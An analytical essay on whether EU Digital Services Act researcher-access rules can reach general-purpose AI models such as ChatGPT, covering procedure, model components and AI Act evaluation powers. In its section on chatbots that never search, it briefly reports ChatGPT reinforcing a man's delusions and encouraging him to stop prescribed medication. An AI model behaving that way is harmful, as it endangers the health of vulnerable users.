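# Extending vetted researcher access under the EU Digital Services Act to general-purpose AI models

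## What Article 40 gives researchers, and what there is to open in an AI model

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's 2022 law on online intermediary services, the companies that carry, store or help people find content from others. *Digital Services Act* (2022), the European Parliament's summary of the law, gives social media and marketplaces as examples. Article 40 requires the largest of these services to give outside researchers unpublished data once a public authority has approved the researcher and the project. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 covers, among other things, the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but it gives researchers no such right. Extending this access to AI models would require either applying the DSA to them or copying its method in another law. What researchers could access is also a technical question,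 because a model holds very little that resembles a platform's records.

People who study AI models from outside are now in roughly the position platform researchers were in before the DSA. Access then depended on the platforms' voluntary initiatives, according to the *FAQs* (2025) of the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, the Commission's research centre on platform algorithms. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2025) says researchers needed goodwill or personal contacts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside inspection of AI developers, reports that access to the leading models likewise depends on the developer's discretion, and that outside evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or see the model's internals.

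### Who must open what

Article 40 binds only the providers of very large online platforms (VLOPs) and very large online search engines (VLOSEs). A service falls into one of these categories when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission has designated it. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, along with two platforms, on 31 August 2026, bringing the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Because the duty depends on the size of a service's audience, a company that builds a powerful model and sells it only to other businesses has no duty to researchers under Article 40.

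Article 40, available in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, sets up two channels for data access. Paragraph 12 covers data that anyone can already see on the service, such as public posts. Providers must supply this data without undue delay, and in real time where technically possible. Researchers apply directly to the company, which judges whether they qualify.

Under paragraph 4, a Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that supervises the DSA, decides whether researchers get access to non-public data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the details of this process, lists examples of what researchers can request: histories of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, records of content moderation, and the results of A/B tests, in which a platform shows different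 versions of a feature to different users. Seiling and colleagues also include internal documentation, but Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, considers it unclear whether the right extends to internal policy documents, or to facts that a platform infers about its users rather than collects directly. If drafters want AI companies to hand over their internal test reports, the word "data" alone may therefore not be enough.

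Both channels are open only to research on systemic risks in the EU, the DSA's term for wide-reaching harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections and public health. Paragraph 4 also covers research on whether a provider's countermeasures against these risks work, which paragraph 12 does not mention.

Regulators have stronger rights than either group of researchers. Under paragraphs 1 and 3, the Commission and the coordinator can demand the data they need to check compliance and require a provider to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. Researchers get data and the documents needed to read it, but they cannot demand an explanation.

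### An application, step by step

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a video platform's recommendations steer teenagers towards material on self-harm. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from Ireland's media regulator and Digital Services Coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, the team must first consider whether public data would be enough. If not, it applies through the Commission's online portal, either to the coordinator in its own country or to the "coordinator of establishment", the one in the country where the platform has its EU seat. The home coordinator only makes a first assessment and passes the application on. The coordinator of establishment always makes the decision. Most of the very large platforms have their EU seat in Ireland, so most applications end up with Coimisiún na Meán.

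Article 40(8) sets seven conditions, and the applicants have to show that they meet every one:

- They belong to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines it.
- They are independent from commercial interests.
- They disclose who funds the research.
- They can keep the data secure and confidential and protect personal data, and they describe the measures they have in place.
- They need the data, for the period they name, and ask for no more than the research requires.
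- They will carry out the research for the purposes that paragraph 4 allows.
- They commit themselves to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Some of these conditions are looser than they sound. Civil society organisations can count as research organisations if they conduct scientific research mainly to support a public-interest mission, according to the DSA's explanatory preamble (Prighter, *Recital 97*). Under the delegated regulation, researchers have to declare only the commercial interests relevant to the specific project. No condition concerns where the researcher works, and both Seiling and colleagues and van de Kerkhof conclude that applicants anywhere in the world are eligible, although the risk under study has to be in the EU. Paragraph 12 drops the conditions on affiliation and publication, so a journalist or analyst at a non-profit body may use it if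 they meet the requirements on independence, funding, data security and necessity.

If the coordinator approves the team, it grants them the status of vetted researchers for that one project and sends the platform a "reasoned request", which the platform must comply with. The request sets the start and end dates for access and the technical and legal terms, such as whether the team receives files or works inside a controlled environment. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on narrow grounds, and the coordinator has another 15 to decide. Once the team has access, the platform must tell the coordinator within three working days. If the coordinator later finds that the researchers no longer meet the conditions, it must end their access, after hearing their side.

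Much of this procedure dates from 2025. Article 40(13) left the technical conditions to the Commission, which adopted the delegated regulation that July. The regulation took effect on 29 October, when applications also opened. Besides the portal, it added a deadline of 80 working days for the coordinator's decision, which the coordinator can extend if it gives reasons. It also created a voluntary mediation procedure and allowed coordinators to consult independent experts. Platforms must also supply codebooks, changelogs and architectural documentation, and they may not restrict standard analytical tools in ways that hinder the research unless the reasoned request specifies such restrictions. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *Who gets to see inside?* (2025) that none of this affects paragraph 12.

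Van de Kerkhof calculates that the stages take at most 150 working days, about seven months, before any extension. That total excludes the five working days a platform has to request mediation and the twenty the two sides have to choose a mediator and begin. After such a wait, an AI model may no longer be available because its provider has replaced it with a newer one, whereas a platform's archive will usually still be there. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that continued access to a model after its successor appears is important for independent replication. A drafter who copied the DSA's timetable would probably also need to require providers to keep old versions available.

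Researchers must name the data they want without having seen it, so the regulation also requires each platform to publish a catalogue of the data it holds. Van de Kerkhof notes that the catalogue need not be complete, and that researchers may request unlisted data if they can guess what the platform has. Hogan Lovells report that companies fear vague "fishing expeditions", while researchers fear that a demand for precision will stop them from finding risks that nobody has yet understood. Researchers should find it easier to name the main parts of an AI model, which are common knowledge, but specifying training data and internal records would be just as hard as specifying platform data.

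### The parts of an AI model

The AI Act, as the European Commission quotes it, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Large language models, which produce text, are a familiar example.

The provider, the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market, starts with training data, which for a language model is mainly a very large body of text. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and a program compares the prediction with the actual text. The program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error, and it repeats this process an enormous number of times. After training, the weights usually stay fixed. To run the model, a computer needs the weights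 and the architecture, which specifies how to combine them with an input. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and over 80 policy documents for definitions. Their paper, *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, defines "the model" as just these two things, the trained parameters and their architecture.

When somebody types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through the model's layers. The intermediate values are called activations. The final result is a score for every possible next fragment of text. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and runs the computation again until the answer, called the output, is complete.

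A researcher can study the model at any of these points. Black-box access lets them only submit inputs and see outputs. This can catch many faults, but as Charnock and colleagues note, no amount of sampling can efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs. The probabilities behind each answer give a more direct estimate of how often a model would respond in a given way. White-box access also lets researchers inspect the model's internals, and activations in particular can help them find behaviour that never surfaced in test questions. Fine-tuning access lets them train the model further on examples they choose and study the result. This can bring out harmful behaviour that ordinary questions leave hidden, and so gives a more reliable upper limit on what the model can do. Training data help to show what the model could have learned.

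Anyone who holds the weights can do nearly all of this, given enough computing power, and can also copy the model. But researchers do not need to hold the weights to study the internals. Charnock and colleagues point out that a provider can offer activations through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Unlike a platform's recommendation history, much of what researchers would want from an AI model does not exist before they request it. Someone has to run the model on a researcher's questions to produce the activations, and Sun and colleagues stress that these do not persist after the computation. A fine-tuned version of the model does not exist until somebody trains it. Under the delegated regulation, a platform can justify an objection to a request by showing that the data do not exist. An AI company could truthfully give the same reply to most of the interesting requests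 about a model. A clause that only replaced "platform" with "model provider" would therefore secure documents and logs at best. To secure experiments, it would have to oblige the provider to run computations for researchers, or to let researchers run them.

### The model and the service around it

Users usually reach a model through a product, in which the company has added an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives with every question), filters that block certain inputs or answers, and often databases and tools the model can consult. The product also generates records. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, lists among them service logs, the prompts in effect and traces of an AI agent's actions.

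The law roughly follows this division. The DSA regulates services. The EU AI Act has one set of rules for AI systems, the finished products, and another for general-purpose models. Under the Act's *Recital 97*, a model becomes a system only when further components are added, "for example a user interface". Under the same recital, a company that puts its own model into its own product has to meet the obligations for both. The European Commission explains that an AI agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as a system because it has an interface.

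Sun and colleagues consider which components belong to an AI model and which belong to the system or product around it. They count weights as part of the model, including the small add-on sets of weights that some fine-tuning methods produce. They also treat training data as within the model's scope, because the data shape the weights. They assign system prompts and retrieval databases to the product. A filter that is itself a trained network seems to pass their test for being part of a model, yet elsewhere in the paper they class filters as parts of the system. Companies' own labels do not settle where the boundary between model and system lies. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also describes product-level safety filters.

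A Chinese criminal case discussed by Sun and colleagues shows why researchers may need access to both a model and the prompts and logs of an app built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write such material and that their app merely exposed this ability. The court looked instead at how they had changed the system prompt, the safety constraints and the design of the conversations. A researcher with access only to the model could have confirmed what the developers said about its abilities and still not known why the app produced explicit text at scale. Nor could a researcher tell from the app's prompts and logs alone what the model does in other products.

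Different companies may also hold the model's weights and the conversations people have with it. Recital 97 lists programming interfaces and direct downloads among the ways providers distribute models. When a business runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the conversations are stored there, and the model's provider may have no copy. An access right against the provider would then cover only the weights, and one against the business running the service would cover only the conversations.

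The usual shorthand for levels of access is of little help in drafting a legal text, because authors use it differently. Charnock and colleagues use "grey-box" to mean a partial view of a model's internals, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it to mean access to the logs and prompts around a model, with no view of the internals. Permission to fine-tune a model on one's own data is "grey-box" for Charnock and colleagues but "outside-the-box" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. It would be safer for a legal text to name the specific items and permissions it covers, such as logs, prompts or fine-tuning.

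### What a drafter has to decide

Anyone drafting an extension of Article 40 to general-purpose AI models has to decide who bears the duty. The DSA assigns it by the size of a service's audience, which is a poor guide to a model that reaches people through hundreds of other companies' products. The drafter also has to decide which risks researchers may study and what the provider has to open, from conversation records and plain queries to activations, fine-tuning or the weights. Each kind of access needs its own safeguards, in some cases for trade secrets and security and in others for users' privacy. Someone has to vet the applicants, and the national coordinators who do this for platforms may not be the right people to judge an experiment on a model's internals. The vetting body, or another, also needs the means to act when a provider stalls. Finally, the clause could go in the DSA, the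 AI Act or an instrument short of legislation, and that choice limits most of the others.

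## How far Article 40 already reaches ChatGPT and other AI services

ChatGPT became the first stand-alone AI chatbot to come under the DSA when the Commission designated it on 31 August 2026 (Schumacher, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*, 2026). The designation gives researchers a legal route to records of how ChatGPT searches the web. Lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the rest of the conversation, and the wording of Article 40 makes access to the model itself doubtful.

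OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search feature in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), the only search engines designated before ChatGPT were Google Search, with 364 million users, and Bing, with 119 million. Companies count their own users, and the Commission publishes the figures without endorsing the method. ChatGPT's figure rose from 120.4 million for the six months to 30 September 2025 (Lorente and Gardhouse, *Between search and platform*, 2026) to 185.6 million for the same months of 2026 (OpenAI, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*).

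The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), sets the deadline for meeting the stricter duties at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave an earlier deadline, the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December. Until the duties apply, OpenAI has no obligations to researchers under Article 40. In late November its DSA page listed a contact point for authorities, another for users and a form for reporting illegal content, but no procedure for researchers. Once the duties apply, the delegated regulation requires OpenAI to publish a contact point for data access, a link to the application portal, a data catalogue and suggested terms of access. Coimisiún na Meán will decide on the applications, because OpenAI's EU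 establishment is in Ireland.

An AI model can also come under Article 40 without a designation of its own, if a company builds it into a service that already has one. Stieffatre (2026) reports in *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a 'Very Large Online Platform'* that the Commission took this view in October 2025. A Commission source told Stieffatre that the Commission would have reached a different conclusion on ChatGPT if the chatbot had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. The Commission already supervises X, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommender systems. GDN Online reported that the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier promised only a "case-by-case" analysis for language models in general.

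### Why a chatbot can count as a search engine

Article 3(j) of the DSA defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject and that "returns results in any format". In its very short published reasoning, the Commission says that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

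Lorente and Gardhouse had made the argument at length six months earlier. They argue that ChatGPT doesn't need to return a list of links, because a written answer is a result in "any format". It can also be a search engine even though some websites block it, since Google is one and indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. They also cite recital 119 of the AI Act, which treats a chatbot that searches all websites and combines what it finds into a single output as one way of providing a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) adds that the DSA exists to control risks to society, and that people now get from chatbots much of what they used to get from search engines, so excluding chatbots because they work differently would leave those risks unaddressed.

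The case for applying the DSA to ChatGPT is weakest on whether ChatGPT is an "intermediary" service. The DSA recognises three kinds of intermediary service, which transmit other people's information, store it briefly to speed up transmission, or host it. The law professor Joan Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, thought that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of them. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University objects in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law treats intermediaries as essentially neutral towards content that others have produced, whereas a chatbot composes most of its content itself.

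Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts what its users provide, since it stores their prompts and custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. This argument fits custom GPTs well but prompts less well, because few people type a question in order to have it stored. However, the objection would also exclude conventional search engines, which the DSA does not place in any of the three categories either, yet the Commission designated Google Search and Bing. As of February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog, no court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI, so OpenAI could still challenge this reading in court.

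The Commission could have tried to classify ChatGPT as a platform instead. Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that platform law shields companies from liability for what their users upload. That classification would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were someone else's content.

### Search alone, or the whole of ChatGPT

The designation names "ChatGPT", but OpenAI's user figures count only people who use the search feature. MLex reported that in December 2025, before the designation, a cross-party group of members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether search and conversation were one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps. Bassini considers the question still open after the designation.

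If the DSA covers only search, it could apply to just part of a conversation with ChatGPT. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election and then discusses whom to vote for. The DSA should apply to the first exchange but may not apply to the second, although misinformation could appear there just as easily.

Earlier designations give this narrow reading some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking component and not for its messaging service. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because Channels, its feature for broadcasting to followers, had 51.7 million users. A designation can therefore cover only part of a product.

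The comparison has limits. Private messages fall outside the definition of an online platform because it requires dissemination to the public, but the definition of a search engine has no such requirement, so a chat is not excluded for being private. The features are also harder to separate in ChatGPT. A WhatsApp user knows whether they are reading a channel or writing to a friend, whereas ChatGPT determines automatically when to search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46 percent of prompts. On the narrow reading, the DSA would therefore cover a little under half of them, and coverage could start and stop several times within a single conversation.

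Article 34(1) requires a designated service to assess the risks that stem from its design or functioning and from its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine, who advise on technology policy at the agency AWO, see "a case to be made" that ChatGPT's chat function is such a system. If it belongs in OpenAI's risk assessment, researchers can also request data about it, because Article 40(4) allows research on the risks that Article 34(1) describes. The Commission's press release similarly claims powers to investigate the functionalities behind the designated services and "where applicable, any related system", but it does not name any such systems.

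This argument should hold for the model even if it fails for the chat function. ChatGPT needs a language model to turn search results into an answer, so the model is part of how the search feature works, however narrowly that feature is defined. Vermeulen and Lemoine reach a similar conclusion on different grounds, arguing that Article 34 in any case allows scrutiny of how the design of a general-purpose model, "from training data to output ranking", affects the information people receive. A researcher could therefore study the model as a cause of errors in search answers without first showing that the chat function is covered.

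OpenAI will have to reveal its own reading fairly soon through its data catalogue, which should include data related to the risks the company has identified. A catalogue limited to search would suggest that OpenAI has adopted the narrow reading.

### Whether weights count as data

Accepting the model as a subject of research does not mean that researchers can obtain its weights. Article 40(4) gives access to "data", which the DSA does not define. The European Commission defined eight terms in the delegated regulation, but "data" is not one of them. It took the definition of a secure processing environment from another EU law, the Data Governance Act, but not that law's definition of data, which covers any digital representation of acts, facts or information. Researchers therefore have to argue from a list of examples, which the Commission describes as current and subject to change.

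Model weights are data in the ordinary sense of the word, since they are numbers in a file that the provider holds. The regulation treats their commercial value as a reason to change the means of access, but not as an automatic ground for refusal.

The examples suggest a narrower reading, since nearly all of them, from viewing histories to A/B tests, are records of what happened on a service. The closest example to a model is "data on algorithmic or other content moderation systems", which most naturally means information about an algorithm rather than a working copy of it. The DSA's preamble mentions training data and algorithms when it discusses what regulators may demand, but the list for researchers includes neither. The necessity requirement is another obstacle to getting access to the model itself, because few projects on systemic risk could show that logs and answers would not be enough.

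Accepting weights as data would mean that researchers could run the model in a secure processing environment, record its activations, and perhaps fine-tune it, all as analysis of a file they had lawful access to. This follows from two rules that the Commission wrote with ordinary datasets in mind. The operator of the environment must give researchers enough computing power for the project, and there is a general ban on restricting their analytical tools.

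Researchers without the weights would face the objection that the activations or fine-tuned version they request do not exist. A researcher might reply that OpenAI could produce them within minutes, and the regulation does tell coordinators to consider whether a provider's lack of access is "permanent or temporary". But the regulation describes its subject as access to "data held by providers", which hardly suggests a duty to create new data. Activations that OpenAI had already saved for its own purposes, and the results of fine-tuning experiments its staff had already run, would be different because they would be stored data like any other.

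OpenAI might also object that its American parent owns the weights and that OpenAI Ireland Limited, its main establishment in the EU, has no access to them. That objection could be hard to sustain. Verfassungsblog reports that when the Commission fined X in December 2025, it took a "functional approach" to the word "provider", putting substance ahead of formal classification.

A coordinator who ordered access to model weights would not contradict the text, but would go well beyond its examples and risk a lawsuit. Researchers have a better chance of getting stored test results. The list of examples includes data on "the testing of new features prior to their deployment", and a new model that OpenAI adds to ChatGPT's search feature is arguably a new feature.

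### What is public in a private chat

Paragraph 12 gives researchers quicker access, but only to data that is publicly accessible in the service's online interface. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) gives the example of a content library or programming interface for public posts, but ChatGPT has little that resembles a public post.

The case for access is strongest for custom GPTs, because their creators can make them visible and searchable for every registered user. A researcher could reasonably ask for a complete list with descriptions, for instance to find those that offer medical or voting advice. The case is less certain for shared conversations. A user can create a link that opens a conversation for anyone who has the address, but ChatGPT has no public directory of these links. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that the conversations do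 not reach a potentially unlimited number of people, which is the DSA's test for dissemination to the public. But paragraph 12 uses the phrase "publicly accessible", so a researcher could argue for a less demanding test, at least for links that people have posted openly elsewhere.

More depends on whether ChatGPT's answers count as public. Anyone can ask ChatGPT who is standing in an election and read the reply. In that sense the reply is as public as a page of Google results, which also does not exist until somebody types a query. Paragraph 12 applies to search engines as well as platforms, and it would do little for research on search engines if it did not cover their results. On this reasoning, researchers could demand a way to submit questions in bulk and collect the answers. OpenAI could respond that each answer is new and may depend on the user's earlier conversations, so there is no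 common public item to hand over. The researchers' argument is stronger if they use accounts with no history, because they then see roughly what any new user would see. Other people's conversations are plainly not public, and researchers can get them only through paragraph 4.

### A request about election answers

Suppose a university team wants to know whether ChatGPT misinformed voters before a national election and whether its answers favoured some parties. The team applies under paragraph 4 for a sample of conversations that mention candidates or voting procedures, with users' names and other identifying details removed. For each conversation, it asks whether ChatGPT searched the web, which pages it retrieved, which it cited and whether a filter blocked the reply. It also wants to examine the model's internal workings. Under the present text, these requests fall roughly into the following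 groups.

| What the team wants | Prospect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web, with the pages it retrieved and cited | Clearly requestable | They resemble the exposure and interaction histories in the delegated regulation's list |
| Records of blocked election answers and of changes to the filters | Clearly requestable | The list includes content moderation data and changelogs |
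| Results of A/B tests on the search feature | Clearly requestable | The list names A/B tests |
| Conversations in which ChatGPT did not search | Arguable | Depends on whether the chat function is a "related system" |
| System prompts and internal rules on political topics | Arguable | Lawyers disagree about internal documents |
| Tests of the model on election questions before release | Arguable | The tests must count as tests of a "new feature" |
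| Training data about the parties | Arguable | OpenAI holds it, but the list does not mention it |
| The weights | Arguable, but unlikely | They are stored numbers, but unlike anything on the list |
| Activations for the team's own questions | Out of reach | Nobody has computed them |
| A version of the model fine-tuned for the study | Out of reach | It does not exist |
| OpenAI's explanation of why the model favoured a party | Out of reach | Only regulators can demand explanations |

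Even for "clearly requestable" data, the team has to satisfy the coordinator on necessity, privacy and security, and OpenAI must have kept the records. Lorente and Gardhouse note that OpenAI keeps optional temporary chats for 30 days. Because the coordinator's decision alone can take about sixteen weeks, a team that applies after the election will find those chats gone. It would do better to apply months before the vote.

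The team can also improve its chances of getting access to conversations in which ChatGPT did not search by requesting them as a control group for a study of the search feature. To find out whether web search makes the answers more accurate, the team has to compare answers written with and without it. The team can therefore justify the request as necessary even to a coordinator who thinks that the DSA covers only search. This argument would not work for a study of political persuasion in long conversations without any searches.

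With these records, the team could find out how often ChatGPT gave voters wrong information and which sources it relied on, but it would have much more trouble finding out why the answers were wrong. If the model slanted its summary of an accurate news report, the logs would contain both texts but not what in the model caused the slant.

The nearest precedent involves Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with its search results. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated systems, is using vetted access under Article 40(4) to examine whether these summaries undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites. The concern has some support, since Lorente and Gardhouse cite a finding that Google users who see an AI summary are almost half as likely to click through to other websites as those who do not.

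AlgorithmWatch's project shows that researchers can use paragraph 4 to study the output of generative AI. Its task is easier than the election team's because AI Overviews appear inside Google Search, which the Commission designated in 2023, so scope is not in dispute. Researchers can also answer the project's question from a search engine's ordinary records, by comparing clicks on pages with and without a summary. A favourable outcome would therefore help researchers who want ChatGPT's citations and click data, but it would offer little guidance on access to a model. There are few other cases to learn from. PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator had received eight applications from researchers by the end of 2025, and that the applicants had withdrawn six.

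### What stays outside

Article 40 access to a service does not extend to other companies' products that use the same model. If a bank builds a customer adviser on an OpenAI model through an API, the adviser's risks do not stem from ChatGPT, and the bank is not a designated service. Researchers could learn something about the model through ChatGPT, but not how it behaves with the bank's instructions and customers. If a model's developer has no large consumer service of its own, researchers cannot use Article 40 to study the model even in this indirect way.

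Services below the user threshold are also outside Article 40, and a company's counting method can keep a popular chatbot below it. OpenAI counts only users of ChatGPT's search feature. Lorente and Gardhouse argue for counting every ChatGPT user, since any prompt may trigger a search. The choice doesn't change the result for ChatGPT, but a chatbot with 60 million users, of whom 30 million use search in a typical month, would exceed the threshold only if every user counted. A service can also lose its designation. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult platform, in May 2025, and the additional duties lapsed four months later. Researchers studying a chatbot over several years could lose their access in the same way.

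Chatbots that never search the web are the hardest to bring under Article 40. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a model trained on much of the internet does the same job as an index when it answers a factual question from memory. They admit that the DSA's rule for counting users is a problem, because it refers to people who see "indexed" information. The Commission's reasoning on ChatGPT does not support their argument, since it depends on the ability to search. Yet some of the harms that the DSA lists can occur without search. Lorente and Gardhouse describe how ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusions and encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication. A companion chatbot that cannot search could do the same, but unless it belonged to a designated service, researchers would have no right under Article 40 to see its records, however many users it had.

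## What the AI Act provides in place of researcher access

The AI Act covers many models that Article 40 of the DSA does not cover, because the duties it imposes do not depend on the size of a service's audience. The developer of the model behind a companion chatbot has duties under the Act even if the chatbot cannot search the web, and so does a company that sells its model only to banks. But the Act has no procedure for outside researchers who want to study these models.

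The European Commission's *Article 92* reproduces the Act's provision on access to the models themselves. The provision gives powers to the Commission and to its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts. It does not mention applications from researchers, so it sets no conditions for them to meet and no deadline for a decision, and it does not require any authority to make one. Researchers can advise the Commission, work for it, or try to reach an agreement with the company that provides the model.

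### Documents that providers owe to authorities

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training, as Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* sets out. Under Article 53, the documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model, and the provider must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Companies that build products on the model get a separate set of documents about its abilities and limits. A university that only wants to study the model gets only the public training summary.

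Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's stricter tier. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this tier if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. According to the European Commission, most of these providers have signed the Code of Practice, a set of commitments that independent experts drafted as a voluntary way to comply with the Act.

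Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, a provider normally sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report has to explain why the risks are acceptable and include all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office receives it without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary, without sensitive commercial information, only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

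The AI Office therefore holds much of the internal test evidence that researchers may struggle to get under the DSA. It cannot freely share this evidence, because Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Researchers can ask for Commission documents under the EU's general law on public access, but that law has an exception for commercial interests.

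### The scientific panel

Academics have their most formal role on the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office under Article 68. The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel in June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms, and most work in academia, according to the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

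Under Article 90, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk tier. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts and a justification. The Commission may then request documents, evaluate the model or ask for corrective measures, but it does not have to.

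The panel can also seek information without raising an alert. According to the Future of Life Institute, the member leading on a matter, called the rapporteur, needs authorisation from at least a third of the panel's 60 members to do this. The request goes to the Commission, which decides under Article 91 whether to request the information from the provider. The information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks.

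If the university team from the election study wanted to know why the model behind ChatGPT favoured one party, it could write to a panel member, who would need 20 members to back the request and then the European Commission's agreement. OpenAI's answer would go to people who have each signed a declaration of confidentiality, and the team would probably never see it. The preamble to the panel's rules calls for transparency about the panel's membership, its members' interests and its work, but not about what providers disclose to it.

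### When the Commission can evaluate a model

Article 92 goes further than the documentation duties by giving the AI Office access to the model itself. The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has requested is insufficient. It can also evaluate models with systemic risk to investigate risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the panel. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

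Before requesting access, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the possible fines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

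Article 92 is brief on what the provider has to open. It mentions access through programming interfaces (APIs) or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Article 2 of this implementing regulation allows the Commission to request:

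- access through APIs
- "internal access", which the regulation does not explain
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the "system state" during an interaction with the model

The list is not exhaustive, and the Commission can go at least as far as "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider".

"System state" has no definition either. It most plausibly includes activations, and an evaluator who could modify them could test which ones cause a given answer. The list does not name fine-tuning, but employee-level access should cover it, because some of the provider's staff can fine-tune the model, as can anyone who holds the weights. The list also omits training data. A request for information under Article 91 looks like the safer way to get them, because Article 2 concerns access to the model, though the Commission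 could argue that employees can see the data.

The Commission requests access to a model rather than to stored data, so a provider could not object that the activations do not exist yet, as it could under Article 40 of the DSA.

The implementing regulation also addresses the risk that a provider grants access but makes it useless. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. It can set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before a response) and throughput (the number of requests processed in a given time). Providers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. Without this rule, a usage limit meant for ordinary customers could stop an evaluator from collecting the 100,000 answers needed for a statistical test.

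The Commission can also require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A provider that could read the test questions in its logs would learn what the Commission suspected and could train the model to do well on those questions. But logs help a provider detect theft and misuse, so the case for switching them off is weaker for outside researchers than for a regulator.

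### The experts who work for the Commission

The Commission can carry out evaluations itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 3 of the implementing regulation lists what it must take into account when it judges their independence:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources
- earlier appointments to conduct evaluations for the Commission
- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation

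The Commission weighs these factors, and none automatically excludes an expert. This flexibility is useful because outside testers of advanced models have often worked under an agreement with the provider. A researcher-access clause that made the 12-month period a strict ban could exclude many of the most experienced applicants.

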